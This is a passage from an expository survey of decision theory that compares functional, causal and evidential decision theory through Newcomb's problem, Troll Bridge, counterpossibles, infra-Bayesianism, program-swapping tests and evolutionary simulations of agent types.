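*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier form of the problem, without a bridge or troll. One action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action yields 5. The problem is a counterexample to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that used proof length to help identify real counterfactual consequences. Proof length would have been a natural way to separate the straightforward proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 from the roundabout proof that it pays $5. In the counterexample, however, it favours a consequence that does not seem to be a real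 one.

Some researchers hoped to avoid these problems with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them and improve those probabilities over time. A logical inductor can be given a program's code and still assign intermediate probabilities to its possible outputs, so an agent that uses one need not assign probability zero to any of its options. This approach assumes that the agent will meet a long series of similar problems and learn from them. *Troll Bridge* claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent of this type would eventually stop crossing for good. It might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, before it found the argument from Löb's theorem.

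*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) considers how an agent could cross the bridge while fully respecting logic, which means becoming certain of whatever it proves. One easy way is to keep the agent's counterfactuals separate from its conditional beliefs. The agent can then accept "if I cross, the bridge explodes" as a theorem and still use a different estimate of what would happen if it crossed. The post calls any such theory a form of CDT, whether its counterfactuals are physical or logical. The agent crosses only because its designer has supplied counterfactuals that neither the code nor the theorems determine.

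### How far a change spreads

FDT's graphs of subjunctive dependence are one way to supply such counterfactuals. In these logical graphs, the agent's algorithm has its own node, which we set to each action in turn. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, that node has arrows to both players' moves, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. Spurious proofs can't arise, because this method doesn't derive anything from a false statement about the code.

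Someone still has to draw the graph. An agent that starts from a description of the world as molecules or machine code has to recognise which parts of it compute the same function. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it could do this if the opponent's algorithm were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output, but a method might still succeed in many practical cases. Soares and Fallenstein mention that researchers have done something vaguely similar in restricted settings.

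Finding all the copies would still not finish the graph. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph seems to have one node for the agent's algorithm and another for the random event, both with arrows to the opponent's move. Using the payoffs above, we get:

- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

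Cooperation is better by 0.2. But if the graph has no arrow from the algorithm to the opponent, defection is better by 1, as it was under CDT for the copied agent. Even with the arrow, cooperation is better only if the opponent matches the agent with probability above 75%, since at probability m cooperation is worth 2m and defection is worth 3 − 2m.

If an opponent explicitly copies the agent and then consults a random number, its code contains the 80% figure. It is much harder to know how to treat an opponent that never refers to the agent's algorithm but usually agrees with it, or one that relies on a rough model of how such agents behave. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies and much less over programs that merely resemble it, and then ask how this would work. An observed correlation of 80% does not answer their question, because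 FDT is supposed to ignore some correlations.

A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev shows how much can depend on the answer. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor, so she expects it to foresee her choice and write 1 if she writes 9. She writes 9, and the agent, which can simulate her completely, writes 1.

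Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets the worse result. The agent can work out from the other player's reasoning that she writes 9, so every conditional it proves about its own number holds her 9 fixed, and the best it can do is write 1. But she chose 9 because she expected this type of agent to give way. If she had heard something different about such agents, she might have written 5, and the agent could have had $5. The players' code specifies what she believes, but not whether her belief should also change when we imagine the agent refusing to give way.

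### Giving impossible suppositions a meaning

Philosophers have tried to interpret counterpossibles so that they are not all vacuously true. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), argues that FDT needs them less often than its supporters and critics think. Kocurek favours CDT but accepts FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

The phrase "the agent's algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm she uses in the situation we are imagining, or to the particular function that she actually uses. Similarly, the winner of a race could have been someone else, although the person who won could not have been another person. On the first reading, her algorithm could have recommended one box, because she could have used a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading still gives the results that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and Death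 in Damascus. It is close to Schwarz's suggestion about supposing that one is a different kind of person, and to the proposal that lets a robot's code vary with its policy.

An agent needs to make the impossible supposition only if it is certain which function it uses and certain that it would still use that function if the output were different. Unlike most people, a program that has read its own code may meet both conditions, so Kocurek's point does not help much with the two-call program.

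For those agents, Kocurek lists three kinds of theory. Similarity theories add impossible worlds to the possible ones and use the closest impossible world where the supposition holds. This requires some impossible worlds to be closer to ours than others. Theories based on explanation extend causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts, which requires a way to tell which facts explain which. Kocurek's own approach, developed partly with Ethan Jerzak, treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. When we imagine that 6288 + 1048 is 3159, we are considering an interpretation of the symbols that makes the sentence true.

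This approach offers an answer to Schwarz's worry that an agent's beliefs under an impossible supposition would not obey the laws of probability. If an agent supposes that a statement and its negation are both true, she seems to give each a probability of 1, although the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" in her supposition need not mean what it means in the laws of probability. A mathematician can describe her beliefs with consistent probabilities by giving the two meanings different symbols.

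The agent still has to know which interpretations to consider. Kocurek says that only a few are reasonable in a given context and that a complete theory would have to explain which. In Nesov's variant, the predictor runs a differently written program. If we reinterpret only the name "A", a two-boxer would have received $0 by taking one box. If we also reinterpret the predictor's program so that the two still agree, the two-boxer would have received $1,000,000.

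Kocurek doubts that any single similarity ordering or graph works in every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones earn them the most in a range of typical scenarios. What the agents learned would then depend on which scenarios the designers chose and how they let the predictors respond. If the predictors responded only to an agent's normal policy, and the designers counted only its random choices as tests, the agent would learn to use CDT's figures.

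### Planning for the worst prediction

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel start from a different problem in their framework, infra-Bayesianism. It is meant to handle environments that fall outside the hypotheses an agent can consider, or that can simulate what the agent will do, according to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021). An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains that an infra-Bayesian agent instead works with sets of distributions. Each set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning it includes its boundary. The agent picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best.

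To apply this to Newcomb's problem, researchers use the Nirvana trick, in which the model gives the agent an unlimited reward whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Since the agent looks only at the worst case, it ignores these mismatches.

| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
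| Take both boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. The table has the same four cells as the original payoff table for Newcomb's problem, but unlimited rewards have replaced the $0 and the $1,001,000, the two payoffs that a causal theorist uses for the untaken option. With the original amounts, the worst cases would be $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the same worst-case rule would recommend taking both. Whether the rule gives CDT's answer or FDT's therefore depends on how the person who builds the model chooses to treat a mistaken prediction.

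A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* similarly says that the method looks like that of an evidential theorist who gives no credence to worlds where the predictor is wrong. The respondent concedes this for Newcomb's problem but says that the two methods differ in other cases.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* extends the approach to predictors that occasionally err, to transparent boxes and to XOR blackmail. It replaces probability distributions with more general objects and gives a sufficient condition for an infra-Bayesian agent to approximate the optimal decision. By the post's standard, the infra-Bayesian agent succeeds in some examples where EDT or CDT fails. A causal theorist would not accept that standard, because it counts taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as a failure.

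## Testing by putting other agents in the scenario

We could avoid arguing about standards by replacing A with other agents in the two-call program and seeing how much money each one gets. A program that takes one box gets $1,000,000, and a program that takes both gets $1,000. Nobody has to suppose anything impossible or decide what "would" means. On this proposal, the scenario fixes the payoffs, provided we treat it as a function of the agent.

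### A program with a hole for the agent

To write this function, we make the agent an input:

```
def world(agent):
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    visible = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

Nesov's `world(action)` took a choice as its input. This version takes a whole program and runs it in both places.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this outside view is why decision problems look easy to the people who write them. In their problem of the $5 and $10 bills, they describe the situation first and then supply an agent. If that agent does badly, they can try another. But anyone who can do this has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, leaving a hole for the agent, and they think that division solves most of the problem.

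"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game turns his button presses into pictures, so he can press different buttons and see what happens. Emmy is part of the environment she wants to affect. Her choice is one more fact about that environment, and she makes only one choice. She can look at the boxes and, later, at the money. She can't observe that the world returns one amount for her program and another for a different program, because the world runs only once, with her in it.

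Emmy could try to infer the function by reading the world's code or watching other agents, but she would have to decide which parts of the world to count as herself. Demski and Garrabrant allow that "correct" counterfactuals may be an illusion that comes from the way people set up decision problems. But they say that calling counterfactuals subjective would still not explain what intelligent agents do when they make decisions.

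### How much to replace

A designer has to make the same decision. She could write the program as `world(agent, model)`, where "model" is the program that the predictor runs. There are then four ways to fill the holes:

| Program that chooses | Program the predictor runs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | One-boxer | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | One-boxer | $1,001,000 |
| One-boxer | Two-boxer | $0 |
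| Two-boxer | Two-boxer | $1,000 |

These are the four amounts from the original payoff table. Suppose we start with a two-boxer in both holes. Replacing both programs with a one-boxer gives $1,000,000, the payoff for one-boxing under FDT, while replacing only the program that chooses gives $0, the payoff under CDT. All four runs are possible because two different programs can return different outputs. Swapping programs therefore avoids impossible suppositions, but we still have to choose between the same two payoffs.

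A defender of the proposal can say that an accurate predictor must model whichever agent is there, which is true if the predictor has yet to examine the agent. If the designer installs a one-boxer before the examination, she causes the predictor to fill the box, so a causal theorist would also expect the million. If she installs it after the predictor has left, the box stays empty. In Nesov's variant, where the predictor runs a differently written program that always agrees with A, replacing A doesn't change the predictor's program unless the designer rewrites that too.

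The swap also compares two programs, whereas the original question was about two choices by one program. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, has an example in which this difference matters. Two vaccines make people ill for a time that depends on their genes:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | A week | A month |
| Second genotype | A week | A day |

By coincidence, everyone who has ever taken vaccine B had the first genotype. The records therefore show a week of illness after A and a month after B, but a person with the second genotype should take B. In the two-call program, nothing about the agent except its output affects the payoff, so no hidden trait, like genotype, confounds the comparison between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. But the comparison does not establish that a two-boxer who took one box would have got what a one-boxer gets.

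Some scenarios assign no payoff to some agents. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in which the predictor supplies the million if and only if it expects the agent to take one box. Suppose the agent takes both boxes when it sees the million and one box when it doesn't. The prediction is wrong either way, so the scenario cannot contain both this agent and an accurate predictor. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the million, as in Drescher's version.

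### Imagining a different decision function

An agent could also imagine making the swap. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. The agent's actual decision function is d, and she has a list of functions that does not include d. For each function f on the list, she works out how much utility she would get if she used f instead of d. She then does whatever the best function on the list would do.

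This seems to avoid counterpossibles, since an agent could use f. But the predictor studied d. If the agent imagines only that she now runs f, the prediction stays the same, and functions that take both boxes earn $1,000 more than those that take one. To imagine a different prediction too, she again has to suppose that d behaves in a way it does not, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares reject FDT′.

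She could instead imagine that she had f all along, as in the proposal that lets a robot's code vary with its policy, but then she would have to decide how much of the past to change. A designer who installs f before the prediction doesn't have to decide this, because the predictor will actually study f.

### Richer agents and better options

The swap shows that one-boxers end up richer, even if it doesn't show what a two-boxer would have received by one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most important argument for FDT. They say supporters of all three theories could agree that hearing a beloved daughter follows FDT would be great news, because FDT agents get more of what they want. If CDT were nevertheless correct, parents would have a reason to keep their children from learning the correct theory.

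With transparent boxes, the argument counts against EDT too. An agent who can already see the million learns nothing about it from her choice, so under both CDT and EDT she should take the extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that with a 99% accurate predictor, such agents can expect $11,000, while an agent who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million can expect $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty and she takes the $1,000.

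Causal theorists accept figures like these but reply that one-boxers were offered better options. Yudkowsky quotes a version of this reply from James Joyce's 1999 book, in which Irene refuses the $1,000 and Rachel takes it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel says she is the type of person who takes the money, and the psychologist who made the prediction knew it, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She admits she would like to be Irene's type, but in saying so she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Rachel took $1,000 when her only alternative was $0, while Irene took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000.

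People who make a worse choice can certainly do better on average. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Does not have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers the risk for everyone, but chewers die more often than abstainers because most chewers have the gene. If we replaced a typical chewer with a typical abstainer, we would usually be replacing someone who has the gene with someone who doesn't, so the abstainer's better health would be no reason to give up gum.

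Yudkowsky uses CDT to argue that Newcomb's problem is different from the gum problem. If a causal agent could bind herself before the predictor examines her, she would commit to taking one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. She would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that would not change her genes. Rachel wishes only that she were someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, while a person with the gene wishes for a different gene.

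The difference is real, but a causal theorist can explain it by timing, as with the agent about to be copied. Rachel can regret not committing herself before the examination and still take the $1,000 after it. One-boxers end up richer, which shows that it is better to be a one-boxer when the predictor arrives. Causal theorists already agreed about that, and it does not settle what a two-boxer should do afterwards.

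### Decision-determined problems

The causal reply could excuse any theory that does badly, so Yudkowsky tries to define which problems are a fair test. He begins with an unfair one, in which a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order. The superintelligence can read the agent's thoughts, so picking the right box for any other reason will not save the daughter. An agent who always chooses alphabetically does very well here, but only because the superintelligence rewards that method of choosing.

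In a decision-determined problem, how the agent reaches her decision doesn't affect her payoff. There must be a mechanism for computing the payoff that refers to only one property of the agent, her decision-type, which is the sort of choice she makes in a decision she faces at some point in the problem. Yudkowsky's mechanism for Newcomb's problem uses the decision-type twice, at 7 a.m., when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and at 8 a.m., when the agent chooses. The two-call program has the same structure. Nozick's original version isn't decision-determined, because he adds in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Two people who both take one box can then get different amounts because they decided in different ways.

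Yudkowsky says that CDT suits a narrower class, action-determined problems, in which the mechanism depends only on what the agent has already done. No agent can do better than a causal agent on these problems. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made.

Yudkowsky then imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows the mechanism, works out the expected payoff of each decision-type and acts as the best type would. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers have the higher expected payoff, so she takes one box. No agent can systematically outperform her on decision-determined problems, and she does as well as a causal agent on action-determined ones. She doesn't have to believe that her choice affects what is in the box. He points out that she could be a short program that reads a description of the problem and picks the best decision-type.

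Gloria's success follows from how Yudkowsky defines her. She starts with a payoff for each decision-type, and the two sides dispute whether those payoffs are the right ones for comparing acts. At this stage, Yudkowsky claims only that such an agent could exist, not that she is rational.

He also considers the objection that the purpose of choosing is to bring about good effects, so a predictor who rewards people for what they are going to choose is like one who rewards them for believing that the sky is green. He answers with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost her $20 in food and petrol, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 afterwards. He can't lie convincingly, so if he would not pay once he was safe, she leaves him there. She wants only the $100, so she isn't rewarding irrationality. The case shows that such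 problems can arise wherever people judge each other's character. But a causal theorist can still say that the man should become trustworthy if he can, and that once he is home he gains nothing by paying.

It is also unclear whether a predictor that scans brains responds to the agent's decision-type or to her brain state. If the scan is reliable, both descriptions give the right payoff for the option she takes. But they can give different payoffs for the option she does not take, if she could have chosen differently with the same brain state at the time of the scan.

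### Fair problems and the copy of Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. This excludes problems where a mind reader gives people $1,000,000 because they follow EDT, or because they would take both boxes in some other problem. They say that FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT across fair problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where another theory does better.

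In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of fairness, and they describe a case that makes one hard to find. Someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses because she acts as her copy does, while Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win.

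Suppose the game has two buttons, and Fiona's decision function returns "left". The copy presses left, so Fiona loses by pressing left and Carl wins if he presses right. We can describe the payoffs in two ways:

- If we hold the copy's choice fixed, left loses and right wins for every player. The game is fair, and Fiona pressed the wrong button.
- If the copy's choice changes with Fiona's, she loses whichever button she presses, while Carl can win by pressing right. The game is unfair to her.

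CDT's hypotheticals give the first description and FDT's give the second. In Newcomb's problem, the theories' roles are reversed. Under FDT's hypotheticals, each option pays the same for everyone who faces a perfect predictor, so the problem is fair. Under CDT's hypotheticals, one-boxers had better options, so two-boxers can complain that the problem is unfair. We apparently have to decide which theory's hypotheticals to use before we can tell whether a problem is a fair test of the two theories.

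Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a matching game where the copy is of Carl. This seems right for the two buttons, since each agent loses to their own copy. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to turn every problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists.

### Adding the decision rule to a causal graph

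MacDermott and colleagues describe more exactly what each kind of swap replaces. They use mechanised causal graphs, in which every ordinary variable has a mechanism, a second variable that sets how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is her decision rule, which specifies what she does given what she observes.

In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has one arrow to the decision and another to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction. The decision and the prediction then determine the payoff. Each theory performs a different operation on such a graph:

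| Theory | How it evaluates an option | What the model must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision and on what the agent has observed | Probabilities |
| CDT | Intervenes on the decision and conditions on what the agent has observed | The results of physical interventions |
| FDT | Intervenes on the decision rule, without conditioning on observations | The results of logical interventions on the decision rule |

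A physical intervention changes one physical thing and whatever it causes. A logical intervention changes what a piece of code does wherever it runs.

An experimenter could collect the information EDT needs by watching similar agents and recording what they choose and what they get. For CDT, she would run a randomised trial, telling each agent which action to take. She would have to do this from outside the scenario, so that the predictor could not foresee her instructions.

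She could also turn the swap from the start of the section into an experiment by assigning decision rules at random instead of actions. If she assigns the rules before an accurate predictor examines the agents, the one-boxers end up much richer on average. MacDermott and colleagues associate this experiment with a theory they call updateless CDT, which is based on physical interventions on the decision rule. It recommends one-boxing whether the boxes are opaque or transparent.

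Updateless CDT and FDT disagree about a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same source code. A computer compiles the code into a policy separately for each agent, so changing one agent's policy doesn't change the other's. Defecting then does better, so updateless CDT recommends it. FDT recommends cooperating because it considers what would happen if the code compiled into a different policy for both agents.

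FDT still lacks a method for learning the results of logical interventions from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues call this its epistemic problem and suggest updateless EDT as a substitute, which needs only probabilities because it conditions on the decision rule. They expect it to differ from FDT only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

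If a model leaves out information that a theory needs, we can't use it to calculate that theory's payoffs, however detailed it is otherwise. Suppose we know only that half of all players take one box and that the prediction matches the choice 99% of the time for each group. If the predictor acts first, the box is full half the time, so CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. But the probabilities would be the same if the "predictor" watched each player choose and then filled the box correctly 99% of the time. CDT would then value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Data on choices and predictions from another million games would not help us distinguish the two cases. EDT gives $990,000 and $11,000 in both.

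If we add the results of physical interventions on the decision, we have enough to apply CDT but not FDT. If we also add the decision rule and the results of physically replacing it, we get FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem but not in the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. We can work out from the two-call program what would follow from changing either call or both, but not which of these changes counts as choosing differently.

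### Letting the agents compete

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, applied the swap to a whole population. In a computer simulation, agents of different types played a game many times, and those that earned more were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Topper hoped the experiment would settle whether FDT's strange-looking choices are an advantage.

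The first game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperated and agents that always defected. The defectors stood in for CDT, which always defects in this game. In each of 750 generations, the program paired the agents at random 100 times, then replaced 1% of them according to their earnings and changed the type of another 0.1% at random.

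Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type, which was right 90% of the time. The signal did not affect what CDT agents chose. An FDT agent cooperated if the signal identified its opponent as another FDT agent, because it assumed that an FDT opponent who received the same signal would also cooperate. Otherwise it defected. Topper calculated the average payoffs in the first generation as 6.8 for FDT, 6.1 for CDT and 3.1 for the cooperators.

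FDT also spread when Topper chose the payoffs at random, and it eventually took over a population that began with a large majority of CDT agents. But when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They needed a signal accuracy of about 65% to do better.

The result depended just as much on no type being able to fake the signal. Suppose we add agents that look like FDT agents to others but always defect. Against an FDT agent, an impostor would get 10 in the 90% of cases where its opponent mistook it for one and 4 in the rest, an average of 9.4. Two FDT agents average only 6.7 against each other, so the impostors would do better than real FDT agents and could spread among them. FDT succeeded partly because Topper gave each type a signal that usually revealed how it would behave.

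The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for 3,000 agents divided equally between CDT and FDT. The large reward was 10,000, the small one was 1,000 and the predictor was 99% accurate. With p for the accuracy, the formulas in Topper's paper give:

- FDT: 10,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 9,910
- CDT: 11,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,100

FDT spread so fast that starting with only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations. Topper also ran the game six times with random rewards and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of the runs, and the lowest accuracy among those was 68.9%.

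A causal theorist could have predicted this. The predictor examines each agent after the simulation has given it a type, and it is equally accurate for every type, so an agent's type causes both the prediction and the choice. A causal theorist who had to choose an agent's type before the game would choose FDT. The simulation never shows what a CDT agent would have received by leaving the small reward behind once the predictor had filled the large box. Under the rules of the game, that agent would have received 10,000 instead of 11,000.

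In the third game, each agent guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the population guessed at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. Topper had the FDT agents assume that all FDT agents would make the same guess. The CDT agents left other CDT agents out of their calculations. In the first round, CDT agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the average. The population eventually settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

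Topper concedes that this treatment of CDT is rather shallow. CDT tells an agent to hold other people's guesses fixed when comparing its own options, but it doesn't tell the agent to ignore them. Suppose the CDT agents had also expected other CDT agents to guess as they did. In a large population, one agent's guess hardly affects the average, so CDT and FDT agents would be looking for the same number, g:

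g = ⅔ × (⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × g)

The solution is 20. Both types would have guessed it, and neither would have had an advantage.
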